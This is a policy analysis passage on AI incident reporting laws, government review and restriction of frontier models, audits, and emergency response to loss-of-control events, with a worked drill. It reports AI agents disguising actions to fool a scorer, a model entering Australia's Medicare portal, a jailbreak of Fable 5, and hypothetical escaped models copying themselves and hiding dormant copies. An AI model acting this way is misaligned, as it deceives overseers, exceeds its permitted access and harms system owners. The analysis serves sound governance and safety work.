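- Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control that causes death or injury.
- A model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

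It is unclear whether even the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. The last item might apply, because some of OpenAI's agents disguised their actions and the test wasn't designed to provoke deception. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that the deception didn't show a greater risk of catastrophe.

The most serious omission in these laws is that a developer has no duty to report the theft of a model's weights until somebody is hurt. A foreign agency that copied a model might take months to adapt it and use it against anyone, and investigators would have the best chance of tracing the copy during that time.

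The quarterly summaries are a good idea but slow. A company that sends one on January 1 and begins a dangerous internal project on January 2 may not have to report the project until April. At the recent pace, the length of tasks that models can complete could double in that time.

New York and Illinois have a better reporting deadline than California. Developers there have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. California gives them 15 days from when they "discover" the incident, so a company might spend weeks deciding whether it has discovered one.

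Fines give companies little reason to hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. A company with half that revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. New York cut its planned maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer's first violation can now cost it at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for the same company.

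When a company doesn't disclose a danger, the government may have to learn of it from employees. California bars developers from punishing staff for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. But these protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar protections, while New York's act has none.

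The public will learn much less about incidents than the states will. The California, New York and Illinois laws all exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's first annual summary, with the companies' names removed, is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that.

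### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after it happened. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the case to a series of incidents in which models being tested reached beyond their test environments.

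Reporting deadlines start at discovery, so what the laws would have required depends partly on the day in August when OpenAI found out.

| Deadline | If OpenAI learned on August 1 | If OpenAI learned on August 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | August 4 | September 3 |
| 5 days (EU code, serious cyber breach) | August 6 | September 5 |
| 15 days (California) | August 16 | September 15 |
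| When OpenAI told Australia | September 10 | September 10 |

OpenAI would have missed the strictest of these deadlines no matter when it found out, but it would have met California's if it found out on or after August 26.

Probably none of the American deadlines applied. The New York and Illinois laws weren't in force. California's was, but getting into a portal isn't a critical safety incident under that law unless somebody was hurt or the model had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. OpenAI has signed the EU code, so it might have applied, depending on whether the model and the breach fell within its scope.

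Even if every deadline had applied, the reports would have gone to authorities in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. None of these rules gives a developer a general duty to tell the owner of the system its model entered, or the owner's government. California's emergency office may, but doesn't have to, pass a report to the federal government, which could then contact the Australian government. New York's office will be able to send reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase that might include foreign ones.

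An invented rule could close this gap:

When a developer finds good evidence that its model entered an outside computer system without permission, its security lead tells the system's owner and the cyber agency in the owner's country within 24 hours. She reports the time of entry, the accounts and data involved, and whether the access has ended. If she can't identify the owner, she gives the same information to her own country's cyber agency, which takes over the search. The developer pays 0.1% of its annual revenue for each day the report is late.

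This rule would have got a warning to Australia between August 2 and September 1, still 45 to 75 days after the event. More than half of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew anything, and no reporting deadline can shorten that delay. A developer would also have to search its records for unexpected outside connections, perhaps every week. If those searches worked, the owner would hear within about eight days.

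The rule would produce some unnecessary alarms. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, models took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 8.2% of runs. At that rate, a company running 10,000 such tests a year would have to review about 820 runs, many of them trivial. The rule therefore covers only actual entry into a system. Failed attempts could go into a monthly list.

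### Restricting models at short notice

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could act much faster than any of these laws require. Donald Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 the following week, on June 9, too soon for a full review under the order. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only trusted organisations could use, but it passes risky questions about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

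Three days later, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the two models, including Anthropic employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American, so it cut off everyone. *AISN #75*, an issue of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that unlocked cyber abilities meant to be blocked in Fable 5. The administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

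Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The newsletter reasonably replied that Anthropic itself had decided Mythos 5 was too dangerous for general release, so Fable 5 was only as safe as the filters that separated them. Which side was right depends on how much of Mythos 5's ability the jailbreak released, which outsiders can't judge without seeing the test results.

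The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic built a better system for blocking jailbreaks, and users got Fable 5 back the next day, after 19 days without it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly recorded that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity. The promise to report malicious activity goes further than the state laws because it applies even if nobody has been hurt. But the public has only a report of the letter, and it is unclear what would happen if Anthropic broke the promise.

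At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of trusted partners. It opened the model to everyone on July 9, after the government had time to assess it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. A 13-day delay before general release does much less damage than a sudden withdrawal afterwards, because few users have built anything on the model yet.

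The preview was still a poor way to decide who gets a powerful model first. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, notes that the list of partners was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. A bank or hospital that needed the model to find its own security flaws had no way to ask for access. OpenAI complied but said this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default.

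### The unpublished framework

By August, the White House had a more regular procedure, in which companies can voluntarily submit a frontier model for up to 30 days of government review before release. Officials briefed the main AI companies privately on August 4 and don't plan to publish the details, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*.

Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret, but secrecy about the procedure is much harder to defend. The procedure includes which official decides, what happens after a bad result and how a company can object. Companies that haven't been briefed can't prepare for the rules, and voters can't tell whether officials apply them evenly. Senate Democrats have asked for a public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, has filed a freedom of information request for this one.

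The review also covers only cyber abilities, so it might not flag a model that could help make a biological weapon. Because it takes place before release, it misses models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the trouble in the Hugging Face attack.

It is still unclear how voluntary the review is. After what happened in June, a company may well expect an order if it refuses. This implied threat gives the framework some force, but relying on it is awkward because a company can't easily challenge it in court and officials never have to justify it.

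In mid-August the White House was reportedly planning to include open models in voluntary pre-release review once they reach frontier-level abilities. Review before release matters even more for open models because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. But a voluntary American review wouldn't cover models from a Chinese developer that didn't take part, and the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber abilities.

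### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from entering other people's systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
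- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own check.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also does little to close the information gap between companies and governments, because audit findings go to the board. If an auditor discovered that a model had been entering hospital networks, nothing in the four layers would require anyone to tell a health ministry. Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force has suggested letting the government check compliance, which would help.

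On December 3, officials met the companies to discuss how to carry out the accord, and the White House announced the dated milestones that CNA (2026) reports.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for controls on alignment and unexpected access to other systems |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
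| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has named an auditor by December 31, but will find it harder to judge whether the auditor is any good. The companies had 28 days from the meeting to find one, so some will probably choose a firm that already works for them. Outsiders will also learn little from the minimum standards if each company writes its own and keeps them private.

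A voluntary promise can still gain some legal force. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, California's attorney general could probably sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but evidence revealed in court might hurt the company more.

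### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is following the Illinois law and its own safety framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

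The auditor can read unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the law, but the state receives only the redacted report. Officials who want to know why a passage was redacted have to take the company's explanation largely on trust. The audit also measures compliance rather than safety, so a developer whose framework sets a very high threshold for danger could pass every year by following it.

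The larger problem may be that these audits start too late. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, AI will already have taken over most AI research when the first audits begin. An earlier version of SB 53 also included audits, starting in 2030, but legislators dropped them to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

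Under the Illinois rules, the developer still chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. A state could address this by keeping a register of approved auditors, checking a sample of their work and removing careless auditors. It could also assign auditors at random. But few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those who do have worked for the developers. A strict register might contain three firms, each with a long waiting list. It would make sense to start with a loose register and tighten it as more firms appear.

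Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months, can see much more than an annual auditor. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic and Apollo Research's planned four months at OpenAI both cover internal models that the public can't use. An evaluator who is present when a model first misbehaves could report it the same day, whereas an annual audit might not find it until months later.

But the company decides whether to invite embedded evaluators back, and its redactions can remove the evidence behind their conclusions, as happened to METR. Evaluators who work alongside a company's researchers for four months may also come to share their outlook. One safeguard would be a contract that lets evaluators go straight to a national AI security institute if they find a serious danger and the company hasn't reported it within, say, three days. Governments could encourage this by accepting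 such evaluations as part of a required audit only if the contract includes that right.

### Comparing the routes

Testing agreements between developers and AI security institutes are the oldest of these routes, and their main strength is still the testers' independence. But a company can release a model whatever the testers find, as OpenAI did with Astra. Secrecy is a further problem at the American centre, which administration officials reportedly told in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

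| Route | Speed | Independence | Openness | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute testing agreements | Before release, if the company gives access in time | Good | Good in the UK, poor in the US | None |
| Export-control order | Three days after Fable 5's release | Independent of the company, exposed to politics | Poor | Very strong |
| Limited preview at the government's request | 13 days for GPT-5.6 | As for the order | Poor: secret list of partners | Informal pressure |
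| White House framework | Up to 30 days before release | As for the order | Very poor: unpublished | Voluntary, with an implied threat |
| White House Accord | First milestones in December 2026 | Depends on the auditor each company picks | Unclear | None of its own |
| Illinois audits | Yearly from 2028 | Fair: the developer chooses and pays | Fair: redacted report | Fines of up to $3 million |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially the same day | Fair: they need an invitation | Fair: the company can redact | Only by contract |

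The routes that can compel a company are also the least open, and the more open ones mostly depend on the company's goodwill. A statute could be both binding and open. It could let officials delay a release for 30 days, require them to publish their reasons, and let the company appeal to a judge within a week. A law like this would have served Anthropic better in June and left the government with just as much power to stop a dangerous model.

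Opponents of heavier regulation would reply that the government isn't competent to use such a power, and they have a point. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which is roughly 57 new models a year. If each review took five people one month, the reviews would occupy 24 people full-time, which is most of the staff that the American centre could afford on its 2026 allocation. Reviews would soon run late, delaying models for people who could benefit from them, including those who defend networks.

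Fable 5's suspension shows that a badly aimed order can take a product away from millions of lawful users because of one flaw, and that the company may then make its filters too strict for fear of another order. A Steptoe article reports that the model had refused harmless questions about patents because the patents covered drugs, and that it seemed to refuse even more readily after its return. A government with the power to block releases could also use it to punish a company whose politics it dislikes.

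These objections apply mainly to letting officials approve or block models. They apply little to a duty to pass on information, since phoning the owner of a hacked system takes almost no effort and delays no release. Most of CSET's proposals involve passing on information, including a secure line for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside researchers who test models. Many of CSET's measures would need no new law.

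OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) supports a federal law that would require the government to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The evaluators could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If they missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. The proposal would also require annual audits, government certification of outside assessors, and regular assessments of how far companies have automated their own research. In return, the federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

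Much of this is sensible. A deadline protects companies from delays at an understaffed agency, and regular assessments would cover internal models that a pre-release check misses. OpenAI would also make unauthorised access to sensitive weights a reportable incident, apparently even if nobody has been hurt, which would improve on the state laws. But an agency underfunded by Congress would routinely miss its deadlines, making the mandatory evaluation optional in practice.

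OpenAI's blueprint would have companies report critical incidents "involving deployed models", which leaves out models still in testing. Sixteen days after its publication, OpenAI's model entered the Medicare portal. If that model was still in testing, the proposal would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone.

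## Responding when an AI system causes an emergency

A government will probably have to act before anyone understands what a dangerous model is doing, even if it hears about the model at once. OpenAI had all the records of the July attack on Hugging Face, but needed three days after Hugging Face disclosed it to work out that its own agents were responsible. A response plan settles in advance how people will detect an incident, confirm it, rate its severity, choose who leads, contain the AI system, warn those at risk, restore services and learn from what happened. Researchers have concentrated on prevention and done very little work on what to do once a system is outside human control, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026).

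### What counts as an incident

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The report found no clear thresholds for when such an event should trigger an emergency response. An official on call would therefore have to work out whether there was an emergency while deciding how to respond.

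Recent American guidance is more precise. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the agency that defends critical infrastructure, published ten practices for incidents that arise while companies train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, such as making unauthorised payments or moving machinery. If an attacker hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, its actions count as instructed, so this would not be a control incident. That distinction helps engineers find the cause, but it would be a poor test for declaring an emergency. Losing its records harms a hospital just as much in either case, and it may take days to learn whether an attacker was involved.

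Gruetzemacher uses a narrower definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which the AI is outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition keeps attention on catastrophes, but responders can't apply it in the first hour because they learn how hard it is to regain control only by trying.

### Detecting and confirming

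The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Resource acquisition is probably the most useful sign in an emergency because it leaves traces outside the developer, such as new accounts, payments and network traffic. The first person to notice may work for a cloud provider or an organisation the system has harmed, so the developer and the government each need a phone line that is open to outsiders and staffed day and night.

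Most alarms will be false, because real escapes are rare. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 accounts, one of which is running an escaped model. If the check catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts, it produces about 100 false alarms, and any given alarm has less than a 1% chance of being real. A second check of the same quality would leave about one false alarm, so an account flagged by both checks would have a roughly even chance of being a real case. But the two checks have to be independent, because two programs that both look for unusually heavy computing will wrongly flag the same accounts, such as a physics laboratory's.

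Confirmation also needs a deadline. A plan might allow two hours, after which responders take whatever steps they can easily reverse, even if they are still unsure.

### Grading severity

People can tell from an incident's grade how senior the decision-maker should be and which powers they may use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) places incidents on two axes, severity (how many people the incident affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The last column below is a judgement about how the Hugging Face attack would rate on each scale.

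| Scale | Grades | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation: some harm, fairly easy to contain. Bounded: great damage, difficult but possible to contain. Strict: as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction | Deviation |
| Gruetzemacher | Class 0: no significant limits on infrastructure. Class 1: partial shutdown of computing or networks. Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown, including power | Class 0 at most |
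| Institute for Security and Technology | Level 0: no signs. Level 1: signs in research only. Levels 2–4: increasingly common or harmful in real use. Level 5: control has fundamentally failed | Level 1 as a test; Level 4 if concealment and real harm count |

None of these scales works well in the first hour of an emergency. Stix and colleagues use economic damage as a stand-in for both of their axes, and nobody can add up the damage until later. Gruetzemacher's classes depend on how drastic a response the incident requires, which is what officials are still trying to work out. The Institute's levels mostly measure how widespread a behaviour has become, so they are better for monitoring a trend than for managing one crisis.

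An emergency scale could instead use facts that responders are likely to have. Here is an invented one.

| Grade | What responders know | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model broke its limits, and the developer has stopped it | The developer reports within 24 hours |
| 2 | A model is running where its developer can't stop it | A lead agency takes over within an hour; providers cut off named accounts and keep records |
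| 3 | Copies are spreading, or essential services are failing | A minister may use emergency powers for 72 hours |

The responders would choose the highest grade they think is at least 10% likely to be right, and reconsider it every four hours. They would often grade too high at first, which is tolerable if lowering a grade is as easy as raising it.

### Who takes charge

All three plans include steps for developers to take before an incident. Somani and colleagues want developers to write and rehearse escalation rules and to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Stix and colleagues advise giving an AI system only the tools and permissions its task requires, particularly in critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research. Gruetzemacher proposes that companies install automatic kill switches.

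For governments, Somani and colleagues recommend an agreed definition, better tracking of computing resources and perhaps mandatory reporting. Stix and colleagues call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Gruetzemacher goes furthest, proposing legal powers to order shutdowns across several sectors, ways to divide national networks, and agreements to shut systems down in several countries at once.

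Compute providers get less attention, although they may be the only people who can stop a copy of an AI system that is running outside its developer's servers. In Gruetzemacher's plan, data centres are mostly facilities for a government to shut down. Providers should also have their own duties to keep someone on call, cut off a named account within an hour, and know which hospitals and banks share the same machines.

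Governments usually choose a lead agency by the type of crisis, so the health ministry leads the response to a disease outbreak. The type of an AI incident may not be obvious on the first day. A government could name one agency to lead for the first 24 hours, whatever the cause, and let it hand over once evidence shows that another agency should lead. The Institute for Progress has urged the White House to set clear roles.

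*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., July 2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to urgent AI threats, including loss of control. It drew on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare without knowing what will happen or when. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, found that the administration's AI Action Plan still left open questions about legal authority.

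Since 2024, California has begun requiring companies to report some incidents, the White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force, and the United States and China have agreed on a channel for serious incidents. The October guidance gives companies a common checklist, but it is voluntary (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Most of these changes help officials find out about an incident. Officials have gained much less power to stop one, since the Force is looking for improvements under existing law.

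China has treated AI as a possible sudden emergency for longer. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This listing gives officials a reason to rehearse shutting down an AI system, but it doesn't show that anyone in China has done so.

### Containing the system, and what a shutdown costs

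Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that work against their operators. When an accident involves AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, an automatic circuit breaker can disconnect them until somebody understands the fault. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already use similar safeguards. If a system is working against its operators, officials should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

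Circuit breakers are cheap and fast, but they sometimes trip by mistake. If a breaker checks 1,000 systems every hour and is wrong once in a million checks, it will trip by mistake about nine times a year. A research laboratory could tolerate that but a hospital network couldn't, so hospital breakers should probably isolate the AI tools and leave everything else running.

A partial shutdown may delay an adversarial AI system only briefly. Suppose an escaped model's copies double every six hours. If responders remove 90% of them, the number recovers in about 20 hours. If they remove 99%, it recovers in about 40 hours. Getting from 90% to 99% might mean switching off a whole cloud region instead of a few accounts, which would do more harm. That could still be worth it if responders can use the extra 20 hours to find the remaining copies. If they have no plan for doing so, they would do better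 to repeat the smaller shutdown every day.

Broad shutdowns can also kill people. A cloud region that hosts copies of the AI system may also host hospital records, card payments and the responders' own phone systems. Gruetzemacher expects that cutting off digital infrastructure for days could cause severe shortages, and that shutting down power and other critical infrastructure could affect billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. He therefore reserves the most extreme measures for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently.

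He suggests that a shutdown becomes justified when the damage from the incident exceeds roughly the damage the shutdown would do. If that means damage already done, the rule would make governments act too late. Suppose a shutdown would cost $10 billion, and an incident has done $1 billion of damage and is doubling daily. A government that waited for the two figures to match would act more than three days later, after $10 billion of damage, and still incur the $10 billion cost of the shutdown. It should instead compare the cost of the shutdown with the damage the shutdown can still prevent, allowing for the chance that the alarm is false.

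Preparation can lower the probability of danger at which a shutdown is justified. If a shutdown would cause 30 units of harm and avoid a loss of 100, the cost-loss rule supports it only when the danger is at least 30% likely. If hospitals have paper procedures and banks can process basic payments offline, the harm might fall to 10 and the threshold to 10%. Gruetzemacher similarly argues for stockpiling food and medicines, because leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know people will survive it.

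Some services will need exemptions, but the AI could hide on any exempted computer. The list of exemptions should therefore be short and include only computers that engineers can check by hand.

### Warning the public and other states

An early warning gives people time to protect themselves, but a false one can cause panic and make them ignore the next warning. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead officials to "cry wolf" and turn the public against the idea of loss of control.

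Officials can avoid much of this conflict by warning different people at different times. Suppose a private warning to hospitals, banks and network operators would cause 1 unit of harm and, if the danger is real, prevent 40. It is worth sending if the danger is more than 2.5% likely. If a public warning would then cause another 20 units of harm and prevent another 40, officials should wait until the danger is more than 50% likely before issuing it. Officials who took part in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France similarly found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

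A private warning sent to thousands of organisations will leak within hours, so the government needs a public statement ready, covering what it knows, what it doesn't, what people should do and when it will give its next update.

The developer shouldn't be the only one to decide when to disclose an emergency. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies were preparing for a worst case, and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them. Their planning is good, but a company that fears a public revolt has a reason to delay bad news.

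Other governments need an early warning because they may control the computers involved or mistake the incident for an attack. Negotiations were too slow to help during the European exercises. Chatham House suggests relying on institutions that can act without a new agreement between states. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

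### Restoring services and learning

Reconnecting everything as soon as the harm stops could restart the crisis. Gruetzemacher describes how a hostile system might leave dormant copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, with a program that monitors the news and reactivates the system once the restrictions end. This is speculative, but responders can guard against it with fairly little effort by restoring services in stages, in a restricted "safe mode", and by not announcing exactly what they are tracking.

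Emergency powers also need an end point. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that many American state laws let governors suspend regulations and take private property after almost any "man-made" disaster. During COVID-19, several states limited these powers only after governors had used them. Cato wants objective triggers for emergency powers, and thinks a developer's internal warning shouldn't be enough to invoke them without independent scrutiny.

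That rule is sound for powers that last weeks, but an escaped model may spread before independent scrutiny is complete. A reasonable compromise would let an unverified warning justify only brief, reversible steps against named accounts, and require an independent finding for anything broader or longer.

According to iXBT.com's *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), the October guidance also advises companies to find the root cause instead of just repairing the flaw the agent used, record the remaining risks, and publish lessons that others could use. It tells them to notify everyone affected, and if OpenAI had done so in August, Australia would have heard about the Medicare portal sooner.

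### What crisis games can show

RAND ran 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026 to find out what people would want in an AI crisis. Each game used one of five scenarios. Two were about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula, and the other three were titled Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. Players had to respond as advances in AGI outpaced governance, and RAND collected the capabilities and playbooks they believed they would need if public trust, the economy or technical control collapsed. The games belong to a larger series called Infinite Potential, which has included 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, according to Girven in RAND's newsletter.

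*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four earlier runs that used a scenario about rogue AI. Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were taking over factories.

The players badly wanted to know who was behind the attack. If it was China, they favoured preparing for a fight over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks, and they couldn't do both. They therefore looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

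They also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but they had no list of those machines and doubted that the government could shut them down. They lacked secure backup communications, people who could analyse an unfamiliar model quickly, and a response plan. Many noted that the experts they would need work for AI companies.

In the European exercises, criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The government had funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and had to rely on the developer's account of its model. Then a rival released an equally capable open model, and any influence they had over the first company no longer helped.

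Games like these are good at exposing gaps. If experienced officials can't say who has the power to shut down a data centre, that is a problem even if the scenario is unlikely. But games can't show how likely the scenario is, because the designers chose it. They also can't show that the measures players ask for would work, and players can ask for any measure without giving anything up.

The choice of players matters too. Only 17 of the 50 players in the rogue-AI games were current or former government officials, and one run had 1 official among 12 players. RAND could get stronger evidence by giving half the groups a written plan and comparing how quickly each half agreed on who was in charge.

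### A drill: an unreleased model abroad

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a developer in California receives evidence that a copy of its unreleased model may be running on rented computers in an allied country. Someone may have stolen the model, or the model may have copied itself. The developer's staff think there is a 20% chance that a copy is running there.

| | First hour | First day | First week |
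|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows | The developer's on-call staff, security lead and chief safety officer | Both governments' cyber agencies and the provider | Other allies, exposed hospitals and banks, probably the public |
| Who decides | The security lead, on the developer's own systems; the safety officer, on whom to call | A lead official at home; the provider or its government abroad | Heads of government, on a wider shutdown; judges or legislators, on extending it |
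| Legal power needed | None to stop its own copies or make a call | The allied country's power to have accounts cut off and records kept | Emergency powers with a time limit, and agreements between countries |
| Where the chain breaks today | American reporting laws may not cover a suspected theft or escape that hasn't hurt anyone, and it is unclear which agency would take charge | An American order may not bind a foreign provider, and its own government may lack the power | There is no agreed threshold for a wider shutdown or test for ending one |

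**In the first hour**, the security lead stops all internal use of the model and secures the records. She does this by phone because the model may be able to read the company's messages. The safety officer calls the provider and the government. At 20%, the danger is well above the threshold for a private warning and well below the one for a public warning. Under the October guidance, this is a control incident only if the model acted on its own, and nobody knows yet whether it did. It is already grade 2 on the invented scale, because 20% is more than 10%.

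The most likely failure is that a company's safety officer waits for better evidence before alerting the government. Reporting what is probably a false alarm is embarrassing, and the company's lawyers may advise against it. A law that protects companies from penalties for honest false alarms would help.

On the first day, the provider has to choose between cutting off the account at once and watching it to find other copies. Watching might lead investigators to the thief, but it also gives the copy time to do harm. The plan could allow two hours of watching, but only if the provider has first blocked the account's access to other computers.

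If the provider refuses to act, the American lead official can't order it to, because it is based abroad. June's export-control order worked because Anthropic is an American company. In this case she has to persuade her foreign counterpart, who may have no authority to cut off a paying customer solely because another government asks. A prior agreement could solve this by having each country honor the other's request for 72 hours while its own officials check the evidence.

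Suppose that by the end of the week the investigators have confirmed the escape and found copies with five providers in three countries. One provider's data centre also runs systems for 12 hospitals. The probability of danger is now far above 50%, so the governments warn the public. They cut off the accounts at the other four providers and give the hospitals six hours to move to their backups before the fifth shuts down its whole site. The copies there could double in number during those six hours, but an immediate shutdown would be more likely to kill someone, unless the copies have begun to attack the hospitals.

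Someone also has to be able to declare the emergency over. The governments might require 14 days in which nobody finds a new copy of the model, then lift the restrictions one provider at a time. They can't prove that no dormant copy remains, so the developer should keep monitoring for its model long after the hospitals are back online.

A government can rehearse all of this in a morning. The drill should use real phone numbers, take place at a weekend, and begin with the announcement that the most senior person is on a plane. The organisers should time how long it takes to reach someone with the legal power to cut off the account. If they never reach such a person, either the contact list is wrong or the power doesn't exist. Passing a law to create the power would take far longer than correcting the list.
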